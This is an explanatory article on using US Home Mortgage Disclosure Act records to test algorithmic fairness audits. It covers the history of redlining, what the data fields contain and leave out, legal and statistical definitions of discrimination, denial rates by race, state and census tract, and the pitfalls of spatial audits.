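# Geographic disparities in US mortgage lending as a test case for algorithmic fairness audits

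## The mortgage records, the law on redlining and the measures used in audits

Mortgage approval rates in the United States differ between states, between cities and between neighbourhoods a few streets apart. These differences are public because a federal law, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), requires most lenders to report nearly every application they receive, and the government publishes an edited version of the reports. Each record gives the property's location, the lender's decision and some of what the lender knew about the applicant. Economists and regulators have long searched these records for signs of discrimination. More recently, computer scientists have used them to try out algorithmic fairness audits, which check whether a decision system, human or automated, treats groups of people or places unequally.

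HMDA data are appealing as a test case partly because the alternatives are poor. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found that the field relied heavily on a few datasets: Adult, an extract from a 1994 US population survey, in 118 articles; COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores, in 81; and German Credit in 35. They criticised these datasets for contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age. Many articles use German Credit to study discrimination by sex, although its documentation shows that an applicant's sex can't be reliably recovered from the data. HMDA data record real lenders' decisions on millions of real applicants, along with race and location. Their weakness as a test is that the correct answer is unknown. A gap between two neighbourhoods may come from discrimination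 or from differences in the applicants' finances, the houses or the kinds of loan, and the records only partly separate these causes.

### Redlining and the disclosure law

Redlining is the practice of refusing or restricting credit to a neighbourhood because of the race or ethnicity of its residents. The word comes from the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency founded in 1933 that graded urban neighbourhoods by how risky it thought lending there would be. It typically gave Black and immigrant districts the lowest grade and coloured them red. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created a year later to insure mortgages, recommended racially homogeneous neighbourhoods and endorsed restrictive covenants, clauses in property deeds that kept Black buyers out.

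The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes, but residents who suspected a local bank of avoiding their neighbourhood still had no figures to prove it. In Chicago, Gale Cincotta, Shel Trapp and other organisers accused banks of taking deposits from city neighbourhoods while refusing to make mortgage loans there. Their coalition, National People's Action, pressed for disclosure, and Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, introduced a bill in 1975. The Senate passed it 45 to 37, and President Ford signed it on 31 December.

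HMDA requires lenders to disclose data on their mortgage lending, but it doesn't forbid any lending practice or set quotas. Regulation C, which implements the act, lists three uses for the data: judging whether lenders serve the housing needs of their communities, helping officials decide where to put public investment, and identifying possible discrimination. *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)*, in the eCFR, the federal government's continuously updated online text of its regulations, also states that the rule is not intended to encourage "unsound lending practices or the allocation of credit". The original law required only loan totals by census tract. In 1989 Congress added applicants' demographic traits, and since 1990 lenders have reported each application separately, including the ones they turned down. This change made it possible to calculate approval rates, which require the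 number of applications as well as the number of loans made.

### One record, field by field

Each lender keeps a loan application register (LAR) with one row per application and files it by March 1 of the following year. An auditor first looks at the action taken on each application: loan made, approved but not accepted by the applicant, denied, withdrawn by the applicant, or closed as incomplete. The usual approval rate counts the first two outcomes as approvals and divides them by approvals plus denials. It leaves out withdrawn and incomplete applications, so a lender looks more generous than it is when discouraged applicants give up before a decision. Registers also contain loans bought from other lenders, which an analyst has to remove because the buyer never decided on the application.

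The loan type field records whether a mortgage is conventional or backed by the FHA, the Department of Veterans Affairs or the federal rural and farm loan programmes. The loan purpose field distinguishes home purchase, home improvement, refinancing, cash-out refinancing and other purposes. Lenders apply different standards to these products, and demand for each varies from place to place. Pooling the products can therefore produce a regional gap even if every lender applies the same standard to a given product in every region.

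The records also include the loan amount, the property value, the applicant's gross annual income, and two ratios. The debt-to-income ratio divides the borrower's monthly debt payments by monthly income, so payments of $2,400 on an income of $6,000 give 40%. The loan-to-value ratio divides the debt on the property by its value, so a $270,000 loan on a $300,000 house gives 90%. Under Regulation C, lenders report the income and ratios they relied on, which may differ from what the applicant first wrote down. This helps an auditor reconstruct the decision. But if a lender counts one applicant's overtime pay and ignores another's, the reported incomes already include that unequal treatment, and adjusting for income will hide it.

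Lenders must ask for race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants may decline to answer. If an applicant declines in person, the lender must fill in the answer by "visual observation or surname", while on a website the field stays empty. Whether race is missing therefore depends partly on how people apply, and lenders with large online businesses will have more records without it.

When a lender denies an application, it reports its principal reason or reasons from a standard list, which includes debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral (a problem with the property), insufficient cash and information that the lender could not verify. These reasons can help auditors decide what to examine, but they are the lender's own account, and a lender that denied an application because of the neighbourhood is unlikely to report that.

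The location field needs the most care. A census tract is a small statistical area, averaging about 4,000 inhabitants according to the Iowa Data Center's *Census Tracts*, with boundaries meant to enclose people of broadly similar economic status and living conditions. Under Regulation C, the tract recorded is that of the property that secures the loan or, for an application, would secure it. For a refinancing, this is usually where the applicant lives. For a purchase, it is where the applicant hopes to live, and the row for the renter in the example does not record the present address. The property's location is suitable for studying redlining, which concerns where the house stands, but not for claims about how lenders treat a tract's current residents. A low approval rate for purchases in a tract may reflect the finances of outsiders trying to move in.

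Tract data are also incomplete. Lenders must report a tract only if the county has more than 30,000 people, and outside the metropolitan areas where a lender has an office, only certain larger banks must do so. The records also omit people who never applied. A bank that keeps its branches and advertising out of a neighbourhood may receive few applications from it and approve most of them, so its approval rate there looks excellent.

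### What the public file leaves out

*Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2015) expanded the data that lenders report under HMDA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of HMDA, issued the rule after Congress called for more detail following the financial crisis. Starting with the 2018 data, lenders report the applicant's age, credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, the property value, far more about the loan's price, and the output of any automated underwriting system, the software that recommends whether a loan qualifies. Studies of earlier years that use only the public records can adjust for income and loan amount but almost nothing else about the applicant's finances.

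The CFPB weighed each field's usefulness against the risk to privacy, then withheld some of the new detail from the public and made other fields less precise. Someone who knows the tract, amount and month of a loan could often match it to a deed and learn the borrower's income.

| Field | What the lender reports | What the public file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Score and name of the scoring model | Name of the model only |
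| Automated underwriting | Name of the system and its result | Name of the system only |
| Property location | Street address and tract | Tract |
| Application date | Exact day | Nothing |
| Loan amount and property value | Dollar figures | Midpoint of a $10,000 band |
| Debt-to-income ratio | The ratio | Whole percentages from 36 to 49, bands outside that range |
| Age | Years | Bands, mostly of ten years |

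The missing credit score is the most serious of these omissions, because two groups with equal incomes may have different approval rates simply because their credit scores differ. The Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*, an online supplement to a working paper, uses a fuller, confidential version of the HMDA data with exact application dates, ages, credit scores and automated underwriting results. Users within the Federal Reserve System can work with that version, and regulators elsewhere can also see the credit scores. The public has no access to it, so auditors outside government cannot check the results against the same records.

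Banks and credit unions are exempt from reporting if their assets are below a threshold, which the CFPB raised from $58 million to $59 million for 2026. Lenders with no office in a metropolitan area are also exempt, as are those that made fewer than 25 ordinary mortgages in either of the two preceding years, unless they issue at least 200 credit lines a year secured by homes. An insured bank or credit union that made fewer than 500 mortgages in each of the two preceding years must report but may leave out the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, the property value, the credit score and the reasons for denial, unless examiners have rated its service to its community poorly. Mortgage companies that are not banks do not have this option. An analysis that drops rows with missing ratios will therefore disproportionately remove loans from small banks, including much of the lending in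 places where those banks dominate.

These rules may loosen. In *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, an executive order of March 13, 2026, President Trump told the CFPB to consider raising the asset threshold for smaller banks and taking mere inquiries out of HMDA's scope. The order defines smaller banks as those with under $100 billion in assets, so the loss of data could be anything from trivial to very large. No proposal had a date by the summer. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, listed no HMDA rule among the mortgage items in the regulatory agenda that the CFPB released on July 6, and none of the three examples of planned rules in the CFPB's own preamble is about HMDA. The preamble appears to date from January, though, two months before the order, so the absence of HMDA is weak evidence of what the agency intends. The CFPB has already stopped producing, starting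 with the 2024 data released in June 2025, the companion file that listed each reporting lender's assets and linked the lender to other banking datasets, which makes it harder to compare a lender with others of its size.

### How a lender reaches a decision

Each row in the register summarizes a process that takes several weeks, and borrowers can be treated unequally at more than one point in it. A borrower starts with a loan officer, a broker or a website and fills in a standard form on income, employment, debts, savings and the property. The lender then pulls a credit report. At this stage a loan officer may or may not suggest a smaller loan, a different product or paying off a credit card before going further, and HMDA has no field for recording this help.

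The lender then usually runs the application through an automated underwriting system. The two most important are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Both companies are government-sponsored and buy mortgages from lenders to package for investors. Each system takes in the credit history, the ratios, the borrower's reserves and the features of the loan, and returns an assessment of credit risk and a finding on whether the loan is eligible for the company to buy. A favourable result is a recommendation, conditional on the lender verifying what the applicant entered. After an unfavourable one, the lender reviews the file manually or considers another product. Under Regulation C, software counts as an automated underwriting system only if it comes from an organisation that has packaged such loans for investors, or from a federal insurer or guarantor. Scoring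 software from other firms can therefore shape a decision without being recorded in the automated underwriting field of the mortgage records.

Lenders also apply their own rules, called overlays, on top of the automated recommendation. A bank may require a higher credit score than Fannie Mae does, or refuse loans below a certain size. Overlays are one reason two lenders can reach different decisions on the same application and automated recommendation.

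Finally, a human underwriter checks pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, reads the appraisal of the house, asks for explanations and decides whether to approve the loan. Location affects this decision even when the underwriter gives no thought to who lives nearby, because a low appraisal raises the loan-to-value ratio and high property taxes or insurance premiums raise the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender denies the application, federal law requires it to notify the applicant and either give the reasons or explain how to get them. The decision reflects a software developer's model, a company's policy and one employee's judgement, but the public record has only a single code for the outcome.

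### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and a map of approval rates is relevant to each in a different way. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026), the traits protected by the Fair Housing Act are race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of lending and has a similar list. Neither list includes location. A lender may refuse a mortgage on a flat because the building has structural defects, or not lend anywhere in a state where it has no licence. But refusing a mortgage on the same flat because the neighbours are Black is disparate treatment, even when the applicant is white. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff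 needs evidence of the lender's reason: documents, testimony, or examples of applicants whom the lender treated differently although they were alike in every relevant respect.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, whatever its motive, harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose a bank makes no mortgages under $100,000. The rule applies to buyers of every race, but where the cheapest houses are mostly in Black neighbourhoods, it excludes Black buyers more than white ones. A 2023 HUD rule extended the Fair Housing Act's ban to practices with an "unjustified discriminatory effect", whatever the intent. Courts test such claims by shifting the burden of proof between the parties. The plaintiff shows that a particular policy causes the disparity. The lender answers that the policy serves a legitimate need, for example that small loans cost more to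 make than they earn. In the version that Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes, the burden may then return to the plaintiff to show that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same goal. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, but added safeguards against abusive ones.

The second idea lost much of its official support in 2026. Since 1977 the regulation under ECOA had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). On April 22 the CFPB published a rule that deletes this language and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted the rule as proposed after some 64,500 comments, most of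 them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21. By then the agency had told Congress that in supervision and enforcement it now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether the courts will accept the new reading. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on May 27 to overturn the rule. In January 2026, HUD also proposed rescinding its own disparate impact regulation. The Supreme Court based its decision on the statute, so rescission would change less than it might seem to. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means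 for Housing Justice* (2026) predicts that the protection would remain but be harder to use, and that only the courts would work out its terms.

A gap in approval rates is the first step in a disparate-impact case if the auditor can trace it to a policy. In a disparate-treatment case, the same gap is at most a reason to examine the loan files.

### Three measures of fairness

The vocabulary of computer scientists only partly overlaps with the legal one. Here, D = 1 means that the lender approves an application, and A is the applicant's group. The group can be a race, as in most of the literature, or a region, as in much of the work on maps.

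Statistical parity requires that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

If a lender approves 80% of applications for homes in one tract and 65% in another, it violates statistical parity by 15 percentage points. The measure is popular largely because it requires only the decision and the group, both of which are in the public file, but it doesn't account for differences between the two tracts' applicants.

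Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who deserve approval. Let Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. The requirement is then an equal true positive rate, the share of good applicants whom the lender accepts:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A lender meets equal opportunity if creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan in both tracts. This can easily conflict with statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates for all applicants. Suppose 100 people apply in each tract, and 80 would repay in the first and 60 in the second. In both tracts, the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and mistakenly approves 10% of those who would not. It therefore approves 74 people in the first tract (72 who would repay and 2 who would not) and 58 in the second (54 and 4). The lender meets equal opportunity but fails statistical parity because its approval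 rates differ by 16 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires knowing the true outcome Y, which here is repayment. HMDA records end with the lender's decision, and no one observes whether denied applicants would have repaid. Audits that use only the public file usually substitute the lender's past decision for Y. The measure then compares how well a model reproduces past approvals for each group, so if the lender was biased, the benchmark is biased in the same direction.

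Individual fairness drops groups altogether and demands that similar applicants get similar treatment. If M(x) is the probability that the lender approves application x, and d(x, x′) is a measure of how much two applications differ in ways that ought to matter, then for every pair

|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Two applicants with the same income, debts, credit history and house value should have the same chance of approval even if their houses are in different census tracts. An auditor with access to the decision system can test this with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one application that differ only in the tract. If only historical records are available, the auditor has to look for real applicants who are nearly alike in everything but the tract.

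The result depends on which variables the auditor includes in d, and the formula doesn't specify them. An auditor who leaves out the tract assumes that location should never count, which a lender worried about falling house prices would dispute. But including the tract can excuse the conduct the audit is meant to detect. Auditors using the public file also can't include credit scores in d, because the file omits them.

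## Approval and denial rates by state, city and neighbourhood

Anyone can test statistical parity by counting rows in the HMDA file. Published counts usually give the denial rate, which is 100% minus the approval rate if both use the same denominator. The newest file covers 2025 and has records from 4,782 lenders as of June 1, 2026, according to the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal regulators that releases it. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) puts the 2025 denial rate for home purchases at about 7%, where it has been since 2021. *Mortgage Denial Rates Largely Decline in 2025* (Clark, 2026) reports that rates fell for most products but rose slightly for purchases with FHA and Department of Agriculture (USDA) loans.

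*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, by García and Garriga (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a detailed breakdown by race and place for 2024. By their count, lenders denied 15.1% of applications for first mortgages from people buying a home to live in, more than twice Richardson's figure. Both figures can be right, because a denial rate depends heavily on which applications and outcomes the analyst includes.

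### Denial rates by race

In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants in García and Garriga's sample. The official 2023 rates in the CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* and *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024) are much lower, mainly because the CFPB left out manufactured (factory-built) homes.

| Applications counted (denial rates in %) | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
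|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional purchase loans, site-built homes, 2023 (CFPB) | 16.6 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| All purchase loans, site-built homes, 2023 (CFPB) | 17.1 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| All purchase loans, manufactured homes included, 2023 (García and Garriga) | 28.0 | 21.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| The same, 2024 (García and Garriga) | 27.2 | 21.0 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Refinancing, site-built homes, 2023 (CFPB) | 43.5 | 36.9 | 27.0 | 32.9 |

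The CFPB's Hispanic column covers only Hispanic applicants who are also White, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Black applicants still have the highest denial rate of the four groups in every row. Excluding manufactured homes shrinks the 2023 gap between Black and White purchase applicants from 15.2 percentage points to 10.3, but raises the ratio of their denial rates from 2.2 to 2.5. Lenders deny Asian applicants more often than White applicants when the count covers only site-built homes, but less often when it includes manufactured homes.

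These rates also exclude applications with no recorded race, about 15% of those in García and Garriga's data. In the CFPB's 2023 home purchase data, lenders denied 11.3% of such applications, compared with 9.4% of all applications, so excluding them skews the rates.

Black applicants have long been denied home loans more often than White applicants. The National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) gives denial rates for loans on owner-occupied homes, including loans for repairs and improvements. Between 2004 and 2024 the Black denial rate fell from 36.5% to 27.4% and the White rate from 20.1% to 14.0%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose slightly, from 1.8 to just under 2.

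### States, cities and tracts

Denial rates in the highest states are about three times those in the lowest. In the 2023 data, the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, found the highest rates in Mississippi (19%), Louisiana (18%) and West Virginia (15%), and the lowest in Alaska, North Dakota and Nebraska (5% to 6%), Newsweek reports. The MortgagePoint's *Where Is It Hardest for Homebuyers to Get a Mortgage?* (2025) describes these as shares of all applications. RateLedger's *Which states have the highest mortgage denial rates?* (2026), an anonymous tabulation of the official counts, combines purchases with refinancing and calculates denials as a share of loans made plus denials. Its rates are higher, at 29.8% in Mississippi and 11.5% in North Dakota, but the same three states are at the top. For 2024, García and Garriga also find the highest rates in Southern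 and rural states.

A raw count of denials can give a false impression of a region. Prasain (2025), in *What Do Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data Tell Us about the Southeast?*, counts about 404,000 denials in the Atlanta Fed's district in 2024, a fifth of the national total and nearly three times the average of the other eleven districts. But the district also receives a great many applications, as Prasain points out, so the count alone doesn't show whether lenders there deny a larger share of them.

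García and Garriga find denial rates from 7% to 28% across metropolitan areas. Among the large ones, Miami has the highest rate at 21.7%, followed by Fort Lauderdale (20.5%), Houston (20.0%), Detroit (18.6%) and San Antonio (18.0%). The rest of the top ten are Orlando, Fort Worth, Oklahoma City, Tampa and Jacksonville. The last three have rates below the national 15.1%, which is possible only if denials are concentrated outside large cities, in smaller towns and the countryside.

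The tract figures point the same way. García and Garriga group tracts by the minority share of their residents:

| Minority share of the tract | Denial rate 2018 (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 18.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 27.1 |
| 10–30% | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| 30–50% | 12.1 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| 50–80% | 14.5 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| 80% or more | 18.3 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 18.9 |

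Since 2022 the whitest tracts have had the highest denial rate, which García and Garriga attribute to rural tracts with many applications for manufactured homes. From the second row down, the denial rate rises with the minority share, as one would expect from redlining.

The first row rose by 8 points between 2021 and 2022, which is too much to accept without question when the other rows rose by 1 to 3. Richardson explains in *Lending Trends by Borrower and Neighborhood Characteristics* that new census boundaries took effect in 2022 and created about 30% more tracts with a non-white majority. The rows therefore contain different places before and after the change. Part of the first row's rise may come from suburbs leaving it while rural tracts remained.

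Denial rates are also higher in poorer tracts. García and Garriga report that rates in low- and moderate-income tracts are 3 to 5 points higher even after they adjust for the applicant's own income. A tract is commonly defined as low- or moderate-income if its median family income is at most 80% of the metropolitan area's.

### Which outcomes count

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications. It approves 68 and denies 12, while applicants withdraw 14 and leave 6 incomplete. Its approval rate is 85% and its denial rate is 15% of the 80 applications it decided. As shares of all 100 applications, the rates are 68% and 12%.

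Real denial rates vary with the denominator in much the same way. In 2024, García and Garriga's sample had 2,965,000 loans made, 526,000 denials, 134,000 approvals that the applicant turned down and 674,000 withdrawals. They divide denials by loans made plus denials, which gives 15.1%. Adding the unaccepted approvals to the denominator, as the CFPB does, gives 14.5%. Adding the withdrawals as well gives 12.2%.

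This helps to explain Richardson's 7% denial rate. He sorts applications into loans, denials and "fallout" (applications withdrawn, left incomplete, or approved but not accepted by the applicant), so he probably calculates his rate as a share of all applications. He also generally leaves out manufactured homes. If a fifth of applications end without a decision, as in the example, the CFPB's 2023 rate of 9.4% for site-built homes falls to about 7.5% of all applications, close to Richardson's figure.

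The choice of denominator can also change how groups rank by approval rate. Asian applicants withdrew 19.1% of their applications in 2024, compared with 16.6% for Black applicants, 14.7% for Hispanic applicants and 14.6% for White applicants. Lenders approved about 90% of Asian applicants and 88% of White applicants among decided cases, but roughly 73% and 75% as a share of all applications. Neither denominator is correct, because a withdrawal may mean that the applicant found a better offer elsewhere or that a loan officer discouraged them.

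Incomplete files raise the same problem. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analysed over 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood characteristics, they found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have an incomplete application.

The file also counts applications rather than people. If a household applies to three lenders and only the third approves it, the file records two denials and one loan, so the denial rate is 67% even though the household got its mortgage. Places where people apply to more lenders after a refusal will have higher denial rates, even if the same share of households ends up with a loan.

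### What people apply for

Imagine two states in which lenders approve 90% of applications for site-built homes and 40% for manufactured ones. In the first state, manufactured homes make up 5% of applications, and in the second 30%. The overall approval rates are

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 40% = 75%

The two states' approval rates differ by 12.5 points, although lenders approve each kind of application at the same rate in both. If m is the manufactured-home share of applications, the overall approval rate is 90% − 50m percentage points, so each 10-point increase in that share lowers the rate by 5 points. An analyst can remove this effect by calculating each state's approval rate for each property type and weighting those rates by the same national mix, which eliminates the gap in this example.

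According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Shows Lack of Manufactured Home Financing Shuts Out Many Prospective Buyers* (2022), lenders in 2021 denied 54% of completed applications to buy a manufactured home and 7% of those for a site-built one. The type of loan explains part of the gap. Many buyers place the home on land they don't own or don't pledge as collateral, so they take out a personal property loan secured by the home alone. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lack of Financing Keeps Many Out of Manufactured Homes* (2022) gives a denial rate of 64% for personal property loans and 40% for ordinary mortgages on manufactured homes. García and Garriga write that the gap between manufactured and site-built homes is only 5 to 8 points, but their own chart shows denial rates of about 61–65% for manufactured homes and 9–10% for site-built ones, which is much closer to Pew's findings.

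Manufactured homes account for only about 5% of the loans made but a large share of denials. The CFPB reported 2.8 million loans for site-built homes in 2023 and a denial rate of 9.4%, which implies about 300,000 denials. García and Garriga, who include manufactured homes, counted 549,000. The difference is about 250,000 denials, around 45% of the total, and most of them must be for manufactured homes.

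Manufactured homes are unevenly spread, making up 13% of the housing stock in small towns and rural areas, according to the CFPB figures in NASCUS's *HMDA data leads to new report on manufactured housing*. Property type is therefore a strong candidate for explaining the high denial rates in rural states and very white tracts, but the size of the effect needs checking. If lenders in tracts with under 10% minority residents denied site-built applications at the national rate, manufactured homes would have to make up about a third of decided applications to produce the 27.1% denial rate in the table. García and Garriga don't give the actual share, but anyone could calculate it from the public file, which records whether a home is manufactured.

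Pooled denial rates can be misleading, as a comparison of conventional and government-backed loans shows. In García and Garriga's 2024 figures, lenders denied 16.6% of conventional applications, 13.0% of FHA applications and 8.5% of those backed by Veterans Affairs (VA), which makes conventional loans look hardest to get. In the CFPB's 2023 figures for site-built homes, lenders denied 7.9% of conventional applications within the size limits for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, 9.1% of VA applications and 13.6% of FHA applications. García and Garriga attribute the high conventional rate to rising interest rates, but the CFPB figures come from the same period of high rates. The conventional rate is probably higher in García and Garriga's figures because they include manufactured homes.

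Differences in FHA lending would explain little of the gap in denial rates between Mississippi and North Dakota, although RateLedger lists government-backed lending among the causes of high denial rates in some states. FHA loans made up 17.8% of lending in Mississippi in 2023 and 12.3% in North Dakota, according to RateLedger's *Mississippi mortgage lending data* and *North Dakota mortgage lending data*. Based on the CFPB's denial rates for FHA and conventional loans, this 5.5-point difference would change a state's overall denial rate by about 0.3 points, but the two states' rates differ by at least 13 points.

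The purpose of the loan matters far more. According to García and Garriga, lenders in 2024 denied 15.0% of applications for home purchases, 24.2% for ordinary refinancing, 34.0% for cash-out refinancing (in which the owner borrows extra money against the house) and 39.1% for home improvement. The CFPB's summary for 2023 shows that only about half of applications for open-end credit, nearly all of it home-equity lines, led to loans (1.1 million of 2.1 million). Prasain's national denial rate of 24% for 2024 pools all loan purposes.

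The denial rate for refinancing is also unstable. For site-built homes, it rose from 14.2% in 2021 to 32.7% in 2023, as higher interest rates drove away owners who had only wanted a cheaper loan. A city of long-standing homeowners and a city of first-time buyers can therefore swap places in a ranking from one year to the next even if no lender changes its rules.

Denial rates also differ by lender, and neighbourhoods don't all use the same lenders. Richardson found that mortgage companies, which take no deposits, made 64.2% of purchase loans in 2025, up from 44.6% in 2018, while banks' share fell from 42.5% to 30.1%. In 2024, tracts where most residents belong to racial or ethnic minorities received 29.2% of mortgage companies' purchase loans, 22.2% of banks' and 16.9% of credit unions'. García and Garriga find a denial rate of 19.0% at lenders with over 10,000 applications a year and 10.3%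 at those with 1,000 to 10,000. They suggest that the biggest lenders include many mortgage companies serving poorer and minority borrowers. Specialists in manufactured homes may also raise the biggest lenders' rate, since the breakdown by lender size doesn't separate them.

Lender mix is harder to interpret than property type. A minority neighbourhood may have a high denial rate because its lenders are strict with everyone, in which case none of them treats the neighbourhood differently. But residents may rely on those lenders because others avoid the area.

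### Tracts with few applications

The most extreme rates on any map tend to be in places with few applications. Suppose a lender gives every applicant in the country the same 85% chance of approval and receives five applications from each of 1,000 tracts. By chance alone, it will approve all five in about 444 tracts and three or fewer in about 165, giving those 165 tracts an approval rate of 60% or less.

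The spread that chance produces has a simple formula. If each application has probability p of approval and a tract has n applications, the standard deviation of the tract's approval rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.85, the standard error is 16 percentage points for 5 applications and 1.6 points for 500. Real rates vary more than this because the formula treats decisions as independent. One condominium building with a structural defect, for example, can cause a dozen denials in the same tract.

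Most tracts are closer to the small end. The country has about 85,000 tracts, with about 4,000 inhabitants each, so García and Garriga's 3.5 million decided applications for 2024 average about 41 per tract. With that few applications, chance alone gives a tract's rate a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. The problem is worse for an audit of a single lender, because a company with 5% of the market would have about two purchase applications per tract a year.

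Even official national tables contain such noise. The CFPB's 2023 table lists a denial rate of 100% for Hispanic white applicants seeking to refinance with a USDA-backed loan, up from 29.2% a year earlier. The increase does not necessarily reflect a major change, because lenders made so few of these loans to borrowers of any race that the national total, in thousands, rounds to zero.

Analysts can omit rates for tracts with fewer than a set number of applications, but this removes much of the countryside from the map. They can pool several years of data, although the 2022 boundary changes limit how far back they can go. They can also merge neighbouring tracts, which makes the rates more stable but may hide a disparity confined to a few streets.

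### What the counts can establish

Miami's denial rate in 2024 was 6.6 percentage points above the national rate. The city had 18,841 decided applications, so the standard deviation from chance is about a quarter of a point. In a city this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With this many applications, an investigator can establish that the disparity exists and measure its size, which is enough to show a violation of statistical parity and decide where to look further. Statistical tests can make such comparisons for thousands of regions at once.

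A difference in denial rates between places does not establish its cause. The CFPB says in its summary of the 2023 data that regulators generally examine other information alongside HMDA data before deciding whether a lender obeys fair lending law, because HMDA data leave out some legitimate credit risks.

Income alone doesn't explain Black applicants' higher denial rate, although their incomes are lower on average. García and Garriga find that among applicants earning under $50,000 in 2024, lenders denied nearly 60% of Black applicants and 37% of White ones. Applying without a co-applicant doesn't fully explain the gap either, since lenders denied 25.4% of Black applicants who had a co-applicant and 14.1% of White applicants who had none. These comparisons still combine manufactured and site-built homes and don't account for credit scores. Dividing the applications further by property type,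 loan purpose or debt leaves fewer in each group, so a table for a single tract soon has too few to compare.

Credit scores appear to matter in denials. In 2024, lenders gave credit history as the main reason for 36.6% of denials of Black applicants, 30.5% of denials of White applicants and 8.1% of denials of Asian applicants. These gaps could reflect real differences in credit records, loan officers being quicker to help some applicants than others fix a credit problem before the decision, or both.

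Access to loans can also fall while the denial rate holds steady, because people who expect a refusal may never apply. The denial rate Richardson reports stayed near 7% from 2021 to 2025, while the number of home purchase loans fell by 35%, from 4.42 million to 2.87 million.

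## Scanning the map for regions with unusual approval rates

Searching the whole map for unusual places is harder than comparing Miami with the rest of the country, which is a single test. The auditor has to decide where each place begins and ends, and a search through thousands of places will turn up some strange approval rates by chance alone. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that partly addresses both problems. It defines spatial fairness as statistical independence between decisions and location, so the approval rate inside any region should match the rate outside it. The method tests this with a scan statistic, which searches many regions for one whose outcomes differ from the rest by more than chance would produce. The paper's main real-world example is a year of mortgage decisions by Bank of America.

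### One bank's register as a benchmark

Sacharidis and colleagues downloaded Bank of America's public register for 2021, which has over 300,000 applications, and kept the 206,418 that the bank had approved or denied. The bank approved 127,286 of these, or 62%. The public file gives each application's census tract but not its address, so they looked up the centre of each tract in a Census Bureau gazetteer and placed the tract's applications there. This produced a map of 50,647 points with about four applications each. They named the dataset LAR, after the register, and published it with their code so other researchers can try their own methods on the same points.

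The location is the census tract of the property, not "of the applicant" as the paper describes it. Tracts are also much smaller than most cities, though the paper says they roughly correspond to cities and towns. The first error matters because the paper's motivating example is a lender that discriminates by the applicant's home address, which LAR doesn't contain for home purchases.

### How boundaries change the answer

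The simplest audit divides the map into areas and compares their approval rates, but the result depends on the dividing lines. Here is an arrangement of sixteen outcomes that Sacharidis and colleagues use in their presentation slides, relabelled with A for an approval and D for a denial:

```
A A D D
A D A D
A A D D
A A D D
```

A vertical cut down the middle gives approval rates of 7 in 8 on the left and 1 in 8 on the right, while a horizontal cut gives 4 in 8 on both sides. A lender that could choose the boundaries would choose the horizontal cut, just as a political party gerrymanders electoral districts.

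Boundaries can mislead even if nobody manipulates them, because results for areas change when their boundaries or size change. A lender could look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In *Spatial Fairness*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) separate it into a scale effect, from using larger or smaller areas, and a zonal effect, from moving the boundaries. They recommend calculating any fairness measure under several plausible sets of boundaries and reporting how much it varies.

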